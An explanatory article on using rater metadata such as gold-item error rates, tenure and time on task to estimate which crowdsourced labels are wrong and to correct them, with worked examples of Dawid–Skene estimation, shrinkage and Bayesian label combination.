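# Using rater metadata to correct noisy training labels

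## What is rater metadata, and why might it reveal wrong labels?

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples paired with answers. For many tasks, people supply the answers by looking at a photograph, a comment or a scanned page and picking a category for it. Some of their answers are wrong, but ordinary training treats them the same as the right ones. Rater metadata is the record of who gave each answer and how they gave it. It may show which answers deserve less trust.

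Suppose two people label the same blurry photograph of an animal. One clicks "deer" after 2 seconds, and the other clicks "horse" after 12. The two labels alone give no reason to prefer either. But the labelling platform also mixes in test images that almost everyone labels correctly, and its log shows that the first person got four of the last ten wrong and the second got none wrong. Most people would now bet on "horse" without seeing the photograph.

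The two people are *raters* and the photograph is an *item*. A *gold item* is a test image whose correct label the organisers take as known. In *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, Raykar and Yu describe mixing gold items into the work as a common way to filter out people who answer at random. *Label noise* means the differences between the recorded labels and the correct ones. *Rater metadata* means recorded facts about the rater or the act of labelling, rather than the content of the item.

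The deer and the horse are invented, but real datasets contain similar records. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 raters sorted 10,000 tiny photographs into ten categories, giving about 51 labels per photograph. Each rater was paid $1.50 to label 200 images in about 15 minutes, or between four and five seconds per image. Raters saw an obvious image every 20 trials, and the researchers dropped the 14 raters who scored below 75% on these. The dataset's entry in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists rater IDs, reaction times and trial indices alongside the labels.

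Label noise is common even in standard datasets. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that 11.1% of labels are wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, based on one human relabelling. A second relabelling gives 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the "correct" labels are also uncertain. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, cite earlier estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

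### What the records contain

Rater metadata falls into four kinds. Identity is usually an ID number, which matters because it links all the labels one person gave. Working history includes the rater's training, tenure (time employed, or number of labels given before), and past error rate on gold items. Behaviour on a given label includes the time on task, measured between the item appearing and the rater submitting an answer, and the label's position in the session. Self-reports include stated confidence and questionnaire answers.

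Few public datasets have all four, but *dopanim* does. To build it, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) asked 20 student assistants to identify look-alike animals. The students gave over 52,000 labels, about 67% of them correct. Some had received extra tutorials on particular animal groups. All answered questionnaires before and after labelling, including technical questions about wildlife, and they labelled each image by setting sliders for how likely each species was. Raters who did better on the wildlife questions, or who gave the same answer when an image was repeated, were markedly more accurate. Each of these correlations rests on only 20 points, one per rater. Stated confidence also rose with accuracy, though raters who were very sure were right less often than they thought.

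Identifying a single hurried answer requires *per-label metadata*, which is recorded separately for every label. Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) point out in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* that CIFAR-10N, another relabelling of CIFAR images, provides labelling times and rater IDs only as averages over batches of images, so it can't show which answer in a batch was hurried.

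### Why labels go wrong

A label can be wrong for several reasons, which leave different traces: the item is hard, the rater was careless or lacked training, or the rater misread the instructions and applied the misreading consistently.

Hard items may account for more of the error than bad raters do. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 items on which four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and split the variation in error between items, raters and trials (repeated rounds of judgment). It estimates that an item one standard deviation harder than average about doubles the odds of a wrong label, a rater one standard deviation less reliable raises them by about a third, and a bad trial raises them by about a quarter. Ambiguous items had roughly nine times the odds of a wrong label, but the researchers identified ambiguity from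 the labelling patterns, so part of that association results from how they defined it. Four raters are also too few to estimate how much raters differ in general.

Time on task and stated confidence can indicate that an item is hard because they vary from item to item, while a rater's identity and history cannot because they are the same for every item that rater handles. In the opening case, the second rater may have spent 12 seconds because they were being careful or because they, too, had no idea.

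Checking where good classifiers disagree with a label can reveal errors without any metadata, but classifiers also fail on hard items with correct labels. Guo examined the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong and found that 61% had wrong labels and 39% had correct ones. Deleting all of these images would remove many of the difficult examples a model most needs. Metadata is useful here because it provides evidence from outside the image.

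Carelessness and lack of training show up most directly in a rater's working history, especially in failed gold items. But Chew and colleagues distinguish a rater's stable tendencies from momentary lapses caused by tiredness or distraction, and a past error rate captures only the stable tendencies. A reliable rater who tires at the end of a long session still has a good record, so only their behaviour while giving the label, such as a sudden run of two-second answers, could reveal the lapse.

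Misread instructions are harder to catch. A rater who thinks that memos count as letters may work slowly, feel certain and pass every easy gold item. Rater IDs can expose the mistake by revealing a pattern across many of that rater's labels, and so can gold items placed right at the disputed boundary. A record of who attended which training might also help. The audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) shows that errors can be especially common in one category, though those errors may not come from misread instructions. About 10.5% of the labels in this document collection are wrong, but 31% of those in the "letter" category are, mostly at the boundary with "memo", which the auditors' criteria describe as frequently unclear. If every rater misplaces an unclear boundary in the same way, comparing raters won't reveal the errors.

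### Why wrong labels harm a model

Scattered wrong labels do not necessarily average out when a neural network trains on a large dataset, because the network can memorise them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. There was no rule to find, but the network still reached 100% accuracy on its training images by memorising each image's label. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. When only some labels were random, networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and their errors on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

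*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks learn simple patterns first and fit the noise afterwards. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that accuracy on new data peaks early in training, then falls as the network fits the wrong labels too. Fitting those labels also distorts the features the network extracts from its inputs, because it adjusts them to fit associations that do not exist. Limiting memorisation can help. In an experiment on ImageNet with 10% label noise, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a penalty on memorising lowered training accuracy on the mislabelled images and left it high on the rest. Accuracy on new images peaked at a penalty strength where this effect was especially clear.

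Memorising wrong labels does not always ruin a model. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic with 80% of the labels wrong. They could still extract a nearly perfect solution from inside the networks, although fitting the noise suppressed that solution in the networks' output. *Reason to Rote* (2025) likewise describes memorised noise in reasoning tasks as benign. These tasks have an exact underlying rule, and it is unclear how far the result carries over to photographs or comments.

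Most of these experiments also use random errors, but human errors are often not random. The dopanim raters, for example, mostly confused animals within the same look-alike group. A regular error like this is a simple pattern, so a network can presumably learn it early, along with the correct patterns, and stopping training before memorisation begins would not remove it.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

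A *confusion matrix* shows a rater's systematic errors, which a single accuracy figure hides. For each true class, it gives the probability that the rater reports each class. Here is one for an imaginary rater who sorts documents and misunderstands memos.

| True class | Reports "letter" | Reports "memo" | Reports "form" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Memo | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
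| Form | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If the classes are equally common, this rater is right 72% of the time, but a "form" label from this rater is strong evidence and a "letter" label is weak evidence. Raykar and Yu use the same kind of table to define a random guesser as a rater whose answers don't depend on the true class, so every row is identical (for example, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25). With two classes, let α be the probability of reporting 1 when the truth is 1, and β the probability of reporting 0 when the truth is 0. A guesser then has α + β − 1 = 0. A rater who always reports the opposite of the truth has α + β − 1 = −1 and an accuracy of zero, but anyone who detects this can correct every label by reversing it.

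With enough gold items, filling in such a table is a matter of counting. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do it with none. Their subject was errors in patient records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable. The method needs several raters to label the same items, and in the form that Raykar and Yu describe it runs as follows:

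1. Take the majority label on each item as provisionally true.
2. Compare every rater's labels with the provisional truth and fill in a confusion matrix for each rater.
3. Re-estimate the true label of each item, giving each rater's answer the weight that the matrix justifies.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The procedure is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM), which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". It works because careful raters tend to agree with each other more than guessers agree with anyone. It assumes that raters make errors independently. If most raters share a misreading, the first step treats it as provisionally correct, and later rounds can give less weight to the minority who were right.

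The Dawid–Skene method still performs well. In a simulation with invented raters, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found it six to seven percentage points better than majority vote at recovering true labels, because it estimates a full error profile for each rater rather than a single number. Results on real labels are more mixed. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on six datasets and found Dawid–Skene strong on dopanim, where the classes are easy to confuse. Models that add a difficulty for each item were more consistent overall and came first on four of the six datasets, by small margins. In the simplest such model, the probability of a correct label is σ(θ − b), where θ is the rater's ability, b is the item's difficulty and σ is the logistic function,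 which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

### What identity and labels leave out

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels and one kind of metadata, the rater's identity, so it has little information about a new rater. Raykar and Yu note that in crowdsourced data many raters label only a few items, too few for a reliable estimate. One of the datasets that Wullschleger and colleagues used has ten music genres and an average of 67 labels per rater. A confusion matrix for ten classes has 90 free entries to estimate, more than the number of labels the average rater supplied. Practitioners make up for the missing data with assumptions. *VGGSounder* (2025), which presents a test set for models that process video and sound, gave in-house experts with no labelling history an assumed good record worth 50 counts. That may well have been fair to the experts, but nobody had measured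 their accuracy.

The method also distinguishes a rater's answers only by the class they name. If the rater in the opening case answers "deer" after 2 seconds and "deer" again after 12, the confusion matrix assigns both answers the same reliability. Adding item difficulty does not change this, because difficulty describes the item, not the circumstances in which the rater answered.

The other kinds of metadata could help with both problems. A new rater with 30 labels has no usable confusion matrix but has a quiz score, a training record and 30 response times. Data from other raters can show how such facts relate to mistakes. An *error model* combines these facts into the probability that a particular label is wrong.

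Researchers can use metadata to repair the dataset before training. They use the estimated reliability of each label to calculate the most probable true label or to identify doubtful items and send them back for another opinion, then train an ordinary model on the result. Herde and colleagues call this a two-stage procedure and note that it typically needs several labels per item, which is expensive.

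The other use changes the training instead of the labels, so that wrong labels do less damage. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) motivates this with a thought experiment about a lazy rater who answers at random. A network that receives only the images has to memorise those answers as if they were facts about the images. If the network also receives the rater's ID during training, it can attribute the randomness to the rater. The ID is *privileged information*, a feature available during training but not when the trained model is used.

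Training directly on raters' individual labels can work even with a single label per item, but it does not reliably prevent a model from memorising wrong labels. Wullschleger and colleagues tested this by corrupting the labels of 10% of the training items in two datasets. Only one of the methods they compared both reduced memorisation of the corrupted labels and improved predictions on clean test items, though the improvement in predictions was not statistically significant. That method used the raters' labels to estimate how hard each item was and held back items too hard for the model's current ability.

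## How well do tenure, past errors and time on task predict a wrong label?

An error model is useful only if it beats a guess made without metadata. If raters get 66% of labels right, always predicting "correct" is 66% accurate, so a model with 70% accuracy is only a small improvement. By this standard, past errors are the best of the three predictors. Time on task is a weak predictor, at least until it is adjusted for the rater and the item. Tenure combines several effects that can cancel out.

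### How much of the error comes from the rater?

A rater's record can only predict the part of the error that differs between raters. Chew and colleagues estimated that part for their 500 inference items by writing the log-odds of a wrong label as a sum:

log-odds of error = constant + item + rater + trial

The item term has a standard deviation of 0.74, the rater term 0.30 and the trial term 0.22. Their variances add up to only 0.69, while the residual variance in a logistic model is π²/3, or about 3.3, so the three terms together leave most of the variation unexplained. The rater term accounts for about 2% of the total variance.

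The raters wrote an explanation for each label, so an anonymous crowd would probably vary more. The result also depends on the definition of error, and these figures treat the consensus label as correct. Two months after the first round, the same raters reviewed the pooled labels and explanations blind. When Chew and colleagues counted an error only if a rater rejected their own earlier label, the pattern reversed, with a standard deviation of 1.19 between raters and 0.05 between items. Some raters may be more willing to reject their own work. The model has no terms for time on task, experience or tiredness, so it cannot show which facts about a rater would predict error.

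### Past errors

Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, compared raters' histories with their behaviour as predictors of wrong labels. The 106 raters worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. The researchers checked 3,984 of these labels against expert judgments. They built a confusion matrix from each rater's earlier labels. They also logged clicks, scrolling, mouse movements and other actions, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on these logs to tell right labels from wrong ones.

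| Information used | Correct predictions, known raters | Correct predictions, new raters |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant guess) | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| History | 69.6% | not possible |
| Behaviour | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| History and behaviour | 70.3% | not possible |

A rater's history improved on the constant guess by 4 percentage points, behaviour by about 3, and the two together by less than 5. History doesn't help with new raters, but behaviour predicted about as well for them as for known ones.

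Rater identity looks far more predictive in *Instrumenting the Crowd* (Rzeszotarski and Kittur, 2011), in which 21 raters ticked the nouns in lists of 40 words, completing 185 lists in total. Predictions from behaviour alone had a correlation of 0.33 with the score on a list, and adding the rater's ID raised it to 0.89. The training and test lists came from the same small group of raters, so the ID let the model learn each person's usual score. A score over 40 words is also easier to predict than a single label, because luck averages out. Raters were evidently consistent from one list to the next, but that consistency does not show which ticks within a list are wrong.

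Jung and Lease (2015), in *Forecasting Crowd Work Quality via Multi-dimensional Features of Workers*, tried to get past this limit by predicting whether a rater's next label would be correct. They used another set of search-relevance judgments and kept 54 prolific raters, with an average of 154 labels each. They computed 13 features after every label:

- Six describe past correctness: the share of labels right so far, three smoothed versions of that share, whether the latest label was right, and how the running share last changed.
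- One is the time spent on the label.
- One is tenure, counted as the number of labels completed.
- Two describe the topic: whether it has just changed, and how familiar it is to the rater.
- Three come from a time-series model of the rater's quality.

The smoothed shares add imaginary earlier labels so that a short record does not count too much. For a rater with 8 of 10 labels right, the optimistic share is (8 + 16)/(10 + 17) = 0.89, the pessimistic share is (8 + 1)/(10 + 17) = 0.33, and the neutral share is (8 + 0.5)/(10 + 1) = 0.77. The time-series model is x_t = c + φx_{t−1} + ε_t, where x_t is the rater's quality at label t, φ measures how strongly quality carries over from one label to the next, and ε_t is random variation. The three features are c, φ and the level at which quality eventually settles, c/(1 − φ).

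Jung and Lease fitted a separate logistic regression for each rater to estimate the probability that the next label is correct, σ(θ·x), where x is the list of features and θ their weights. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They trained each model on the rater's first 20 labels, used it to predict whether the 21st was correct, updated it with the actual result and moved on to the 22nd.

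The full model correctly predicted whether a label was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the time-series model alone and 59.9% for the running share of correct labels. It beat the time-series model for 50 of the 54 raters. Part of the gap arises because the simpler methods round their estimates. If a rater has been right 67% of the time, these methods predict "correct" every time and miss every error, whereas the full model could follow a rater whose accuracy rose and fell. When Jung and Lease used the predictions to pick one rater for each item, 78.6% of the resulting labels matched the experts', compared with 55.6% when they picked at random.

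These gains are much larger than those of Goyal and colleagues, but they depend on unusual conditions. The test assumed that an expert had already checked every earlier label, which would remove most of the need for raters. With only 30 gold items per rater, accuracy fell to 70.5%, compared with 61.1% for the time-series model. With 10 to 15 gold items, it was between 60% and 66%. The raters were also so inaccurate that their labels on a yes-or-no question matched the experts' only slightly more often than a coin toss would. With limited gold items, the model helped most with raters who were right 40% to 60% of the time. Jung and Lease did not test the features one by one either. Nine of the 13 derive from past correctness, and the results don't show whether time on task or the number of labels contributed anything.

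If a rater's quality drifts, the timing of gold items matters. Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, compared using all the gold items at the start with saving some for later checks. Across 49 raters, spreading the gold items out tended to give better predictions when there were fewer than 25 per rater. They also used unchecked labels, adding each one to the training data twice, once as correct and once as wrong, with weights that reflect the rater's estimated accuracy. One version reduces these weights with each unchecked label since the last gold item, to a half at the second and a third at the third, because the rater may have tired or improved since that check.

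### Time on task

Quick labels might be worse because haste causes errors, but so might slow ones, since hard items take longer and cause more errors. In a dataset with both effects, they can cancel out in the overall correlation between time on task and errors.

Something like this may have happened in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 raters checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Everyone saw the same ten tables, each with a suggested value that the researchers had prepared but presented as the output of an AI system. Right and wrong answers both took 55 seconds on average, and the correlation between a rater's total time and accuracy was below 0.04. When the researchers sorted raters into four groups by time and controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and experimental condition, raters who spent longer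 were more accurate. Tables that took longer, however, had slightly lower accuracy, leaving out two tables that most raters got wrong.

Sorting raters into groups may have helped because raw times are unreliable. A rater who leaves the page open during lunch records a very long time, which can hide any pattern among the rest. Rzeszotarski and Kittur found that raters spent an average of 73 seconds on the noun task, but the times Mechanical Turk recorded were off by an average of 21 seconds. Raters often accept several tasks at once and leave some waiting. Logging when the window is in use gives a better measure.

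A fair comparison also has to consider who is answering and what they are looking at. Suppose Ana usually takes 3 seconds per photograph and Ben takes 10. A 5-second answer is slow for Ana and hurried for Ben. One way to allow for this is to split the logarithm of the time into parts:

log(time) = average + rater + item + remainder

The rater term captures a person's usual pace, and the item term captures how long the item usually takes. The remainder shows whether this answer was unusually quick or slow for this rater on this item. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) uses a model of this form for video labelling, but to measure the effect of AI suggestions rather than to find errors.

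Estimating the item term requires several raters per item. If each item has only one label, the analyst needs a substitute measure of difficulty, such as a classifier's uncertainty, and should compare times only among items of similar difficulty. Even then, the relation between time and error may be U-shaped, since a very short time can mean carelessness and a very long one can mean that the rater was stuck. A linear error model could not fit that shape.

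Without adjustment, overall speed is a poor way to choose raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), total survey time did not reliably separate better crowd raters from worse ones. Education, political knowledge and news consumption did no better, though each had seemed related to quality at first.

### Clicks, scrolls and pauses

Behavioural logs can record actions such as scrolling and typing as well as elapsed time. A careful rater tagging a photograph might scroll back to look at it between tags, while a careless one types all the tags at once. Rzeszotarski and Kittur tested in three tasks whether such differences predict quality.

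In the noun task, a list counted as a pass if the rater classified at least 80% of the words correctly. A decision tree using scrolling, mouse movement and the discrepancy in recorded time sorted 78% of the lists correctly into passes and failures, compared with 63% for guessing "pass" every time. In a photo-tagging task, a model using only total time and the number of different characters typed identified cheating with 93% accuracy. Always answering "honest" would have scored 85%, because only 17 of the 114 submissions were cheats. In a reading test, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.26.

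A model trained on the reading test also predicted scores on the noun lists, with a correlation of 0.49. If this result replicated, it would be useful, because an organisation could train an error model on a task with known answers and apply it to a similar task whose answers are unknown. But 0.49 is higher than the 0.33 that Rzeszotarski and Kittur got by training on the noun lists themselves, so figures from samples this small are probably imprecise.

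Goyal and colleagues found that the order of a rater's actions was slightly more informative than totals such as the number of clicks or the time taken, with 68.4% of predictions correct against 67.4%. A single decision tree given the totals scored 61.5%, worse than always guessing the same answer, presumably because it had learned accidental patterns in the training data. A neural network did not do well either, and the researchers suspected they had too little data to train one.

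### Tenure

Raters may improve with practice and get worse with fatigue. But error rates can also change with tenure even if no individual rater gets better or worse, because poor raters leave and experienced raters receive different work.

Suppose 100 people start as raters. Half get 10% of labels wrong and half get 30% wrong, for an average of 20%. If 40 of the poorer raters quit or lose the work within a year, the average among the remaining raters falls to about 13%, although nobody has improved. An error model trained on these records would predict a low error rate for anyone with long service, including the ten poorer raters who stayed.

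Experience can look harmful when experienced raters are given harder items. Suppose experienced raters get 5% of easy items and 25% of hard items wrong, while novices get 10% and 40% wrong. If 90% of the novices' items are easy and 80% of the experienced raters' items are hard, the experienced raters have an overall error rate of 21% and the novices 13%, even though the experienced raters are more accurate on both kinds of item. Past error rates can mislead in the same way unless all raters answer comparable gold items.

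To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same people for a long time and give them items in random order. Many datasets record only a rater's position in a short session. The CIFAR-10H raters gave 200 labels each, and the raters in the emissions study checked ten tables. The emissions raters spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. They clearly got used to the task, but ten tables are too few to show what happens over months of employment.

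Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed raters for longer. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, between March and May. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The same three students labelled every batch, so turnover cannot explain the decline. Harder items are a less likely explanation because tweet length had almost no relation to agreement, though length is a crude measure of difficulty.

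Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may be a sign of fatigue. Labelling speed was not a useful warning of disagreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off, and the time between labels was almost the same for tweets the students agreed on and tweets they disputed.

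The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines led the students to spread out their work in the later batches. The students were supposed to work independently, but the near-perfect agreement within a minute might also mean that some sat together and conferred. Kappa measures agreement, not correctness, and students who disagreed may have developed different but defensible standards.

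Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Behavior Prediction*, measured tenure by the number of tasks a rater had completed. In a dataset of 11,366 chat messages, agreement was lower on messages whose raters had completed more tasks (a correlation of −0.44). Time on task had almost no relation to agreement (0.04). The researchers interpret a high task count as a sign of fatigue, but people who complete thousands of tasks may also have been careless from the start.

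They also compared ordinary Mechanical Turk raters with those holding Amazon's "Master's" qualification, which it awards partly for good work. Both groups rated the grammar of short political arguments. The Master's raters had completed 620 tasks on average, compared with about 10 for the others, and took 378 seconds per task, compared with 1,336. Master's raters who took longer were less likely to agree with the consensus, but time made no difference among ordinary raters. A time limit that suits one group may therefore be useless for another.

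### Do speed and fatigue improve a trained model?

Ng and colleagues also report that adding metadata to an ensemble, a model that combines several others, improved its performance by 14% on held-out data. The model predicted whether players of Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal, had said they thought another player's message was a lie. It did not predict label errors, so the result is not evidence that speed and fatigue reveal wrong labels.

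Paid raters had labelled other aspects of the messages, such as whether they discussed a move or built rapport. The researchers trained four classifiers to predict these labels and multiplied the classifiers' outputs by a metadata value, such as the average time raters had spent on the message. A small neural network then used the results to predict whether the player suspected a lie.

Agreement among raters helped most, with a top macro-F1 score of 0.553. The best scores were 0.494 with time on task and 0.487 with the number of tasks completed. Text length, which is not a fact about the rater, reached 0.518. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. About 95% of the messages were in one class. A program that always chose that class would score 0.975 on it and 0 on the other, which also averages to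 0.487.

The number of tasks completed therefore did no better than a constant answer, and time on task did only slightly better. Four of the ensembles without metadata scored below the constant answer, between 0.33 and 0.46, which means that much of the 14% gain came from bringing weak models up to the constant answer's score. A second test, on the popularity of Reddit comments, showed an average gain of 12%, but it did not measure label errors either.

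### When raters start from an AI suggestion

Time on task means something different when raters correct an AI system's suggestions instead of labeling from scratch. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, suggestions reduced the average time to label a video from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%, across 180 sessions. An error model trained on unassisted work might treat many of the assisted labels as hurried.

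Past error rates may not carry over to checking suggestions either, because checking also takes a willingness to overrule the suggestion. In a study by Beck and colleagues, raters caught 82% of spelling errors and mistyped digits in the suggestions, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Among the raters who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more favourable attitudes towards it let more wrong suggestions through. Raters spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, so time on task did not help identify the wrong ones.

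Raters who secretly ask a chatbot for the answer are harder to detect. Logs like those of Goyal and colleagues, which record pasting and switches to another window, might expose some of them, but not those who read the answer off a phone. Raters who use the same chatbot would also tend to share its mistakes and so agree with one another. Their records would then look good wherever raters are judged by agreement instead of gold items.

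## How is a rater's record turned into a corrected label?

An organisation with a log of its raters' gold items, tenure and times on task can use it to correct labels before training a model on them. It first estimates each rater's error rate from their answers to the gold items, which may be very few. It then uses that rate and the other metadata to estimate the chance that each label is wrong. Finally, it combines the labels on each item into a probability for each possible answer. It must then decide what to do with the items that remain in doubt.

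### Steadying a short test record

A rater who gets three of ten gold items wrong has a raw error rate of 30%. But among 1,000 raters with a true error rate of 10%, about 70 would get at least three wrong by chance. *Shrinkage* allows for this by moving each rater's estimated error rate towards the average, most strongly for raters who have answered the fewest gold items.

A common starting point is a Beta distribution, which describes beliefs about an unknown proportion before any test results come in. Beta(a, b) works like an imaginary earlier record of a wrong answers and b right ones:

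steadied error rate = (a + errors) / (a + b + gold items)

With a Beta(2, 18) prior, every rater starts with 2 errors in 20 imaginary items, or 10%. Three errors in ten real items then give an estimated error rate of 5/30, or 17%. Thirty errors in 100 real items give 32/120, or 27%, because a longer record counts for more. The prior also moves a perfect record toward 10%, so ten right answers out of ten give 2/30, or about 7%, instead of zero.

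The values of a and b should reflect how much raters really differ. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives formulas for calculating them from an average and a spread. An average error rate of 10% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points gives Beta(2, 18). The spread must be that of the raters' true error rates, which is smaller than the spread of their test scores. If every rater had a true rate of exactly 10%, their scores on ten gold items would still have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, and an organisation that mistook this for real variation would shrink its estimates too little towards the average. Raykar and colleagues use the peak of the updated distribution instead of its mean, which in the example gives 4/28, or 14%.

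### Estimating the chance that one label is wrong

The steadied rate is the same for all of a rater's labels. An error model adds what the organisation knows about each one. A simple version is a logistic regression:

log-odds of error = c₀ + c₁r + c₂t + c₃d + c₄d²

Here r is the log-odds of the steadied error rate, t is tenure (say, the logarithm of the number of earlier labels), and d measures how unusually long the rater took, given their own pace and the item. The squared term lets both very quick and very slow answers count as risky. The organisation fits the coefficients on raters' labels for gold items, where it knows which labels were wrong.

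Such a model can easily look better than it is. When calculating r for a label, the organisation must use only gold items that the rater answered earlier, because otherwise the label's own error helps to predict itself. It should also test the model on raters whose labels were not used to fit it. Rzeszotarski and Kittur's predictions improved greatly once their model could recognise individual raters, but that improvement would vanish with new raters. The coefficient on tenure could also be badly wrong if there are few raters, even with many labels, because 50,000 labels from 20 people contain only 20 working histories.

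The gold items also need to resemble ordinary items. If they are all clear-cut, the error model will underestimate the chance of error on other items. Two interviewees in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) warned that unrepresentative gold labels systematically miss faults in the rest of the data.

Finally, the probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the labels given a 25% chance of error should be wrong. Ranking labels by risk of error is enough for choosing which ones to check, but the next step multiplies the probabilities together, so their values need to be accurate.

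### Combining the labels by Bayes' rule

Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question, and the truth is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the prior odds are even. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a factor for each rater's answer, which is the probability of that answer if the truth is "yes" divided by its probability if the truth is "no".

| Rater | Answer | Error rate | Factor for "yes" |
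|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5% | 0.95/0.05 = 19 |
| B | No | 30% | 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 |
| C | No | 40% | 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 |

The odds for "yes" are 19 × 0.43 × 0.67 = 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. A majority vote would have given "no". Rater A's "yes" outweighs the other two raters' "no" votes because B is often wrong and C is only slightly better than a coin toss.

Now suppose A answered in 2 seconds, so the error model gives A's label a 25% chance of being wrong. A's factor drops from 19 to 3, the odds for "yes" fall to 0.86, and its probability falls to 46%. The best answer is now "no", as it is whenever A's chance of error is above 22%.

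Raising A's chance of error from 5% to 25% for a quick answer multiplies the odds of error by more than six. Time on task has only weakly predicted errors so far, so most error models should make a much smaller adjustment. If the quick answer raised A's chance of error only to 10%, "yes" would still have a probability of 72%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, with weights of 2.94 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.41 for C. A rater who is wrong half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is wrong more often has a negative weight, so their "no" counts as evidence for "yes". A rater with a recorded error rate of zero would have an infinite weight and could outvote any number of colleagues after labeling just ten easy gold items correctly. This is another reason to shrink the record first.

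The calculation assumes that each rater has the same error rate in both classes. Suppose A's 5% error rate is an average of 1% on items whose true label is "yes" and 9% on items whose true label is "no". A's "yes" then has a factor of 0.99/0.09 = 11, and the final probability is 76%. If the two rates are swapped, the factor is 91 and the probability is 96%. With enough gold items of each class, the organisation can estimate the two rates separately.

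The other assumption, that raters err independently given the true label, is harder to repair. If five raters with error rates of 30% all say "yes", the odds that "yes" is correct come out at 69 to 1, a probability of 99%. But if all five learned the same wrong rule from the same tutorial, their answers should count as one, and the probability is only 70%. Raykar and colleagues admit that the assumption is false in their own field, radiology, where almost everyone recognises an advanced cancer. Errors cluster on hard items, so Bayes' rule tends to give too high a probability to a label that raters agree on.

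### Items with only one label

With even prior odds, a single label from a rater with a 25% error rate is 75% likely to be right. The calculation can't overturn that label without other evidence, which usually has to come from a classifier. The classifier's predicted probabilities for the item then replace the even prior.

Suppose a classifier gives "yes" a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the rater says "yes". If the rater has a 5% chance of error, the odds are multiplied by 95/5 = 19 to give 19/9, or about 2.1. The probability of "yes" is then 68%, so the label stays "yes". If the rater has a 25% chance of error, the odds are only 3/9, the probability is 25%, and the label changes to "no". With two classes and equal error rates in both, the label changes whenever the classifier's probability for the opposite answer exceeds the rater's chance of being right.

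The classifier must predict each example's label without having trained on that example, or the same label counts twice. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) ensures this by splitting the data into parts and predicting the labels in each part with a copy of the classifier trained on the others. This does not help if the raters share a mistake, because a classifier trained on their labels learns the mistake too and then appears to confirm it.

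### More than two classes

If a yes-or-no label is wrong, the other answer must be right. But with ten classes, a rater's error rate gives the chance that a label such as "deer" is wrong without showing which of the other nine labels is right.

Suppose a rater with a 40% error rate labels an image "deer". A classifier gives horse 70%, deer 10% and the other eight classes a total of 20%. If the rater's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this rater calls a horse "deer" 4.4% of the time. Deer scores 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 and horse scores 0.70 × 0.044 = 0.031, so deer remains the best answer, with a probability of 60%. But if the rater has the same overall error rate and calls horses "deer" 30% of the time, horse scores 0.21 and becomes the best answer, with a probability of 75%.

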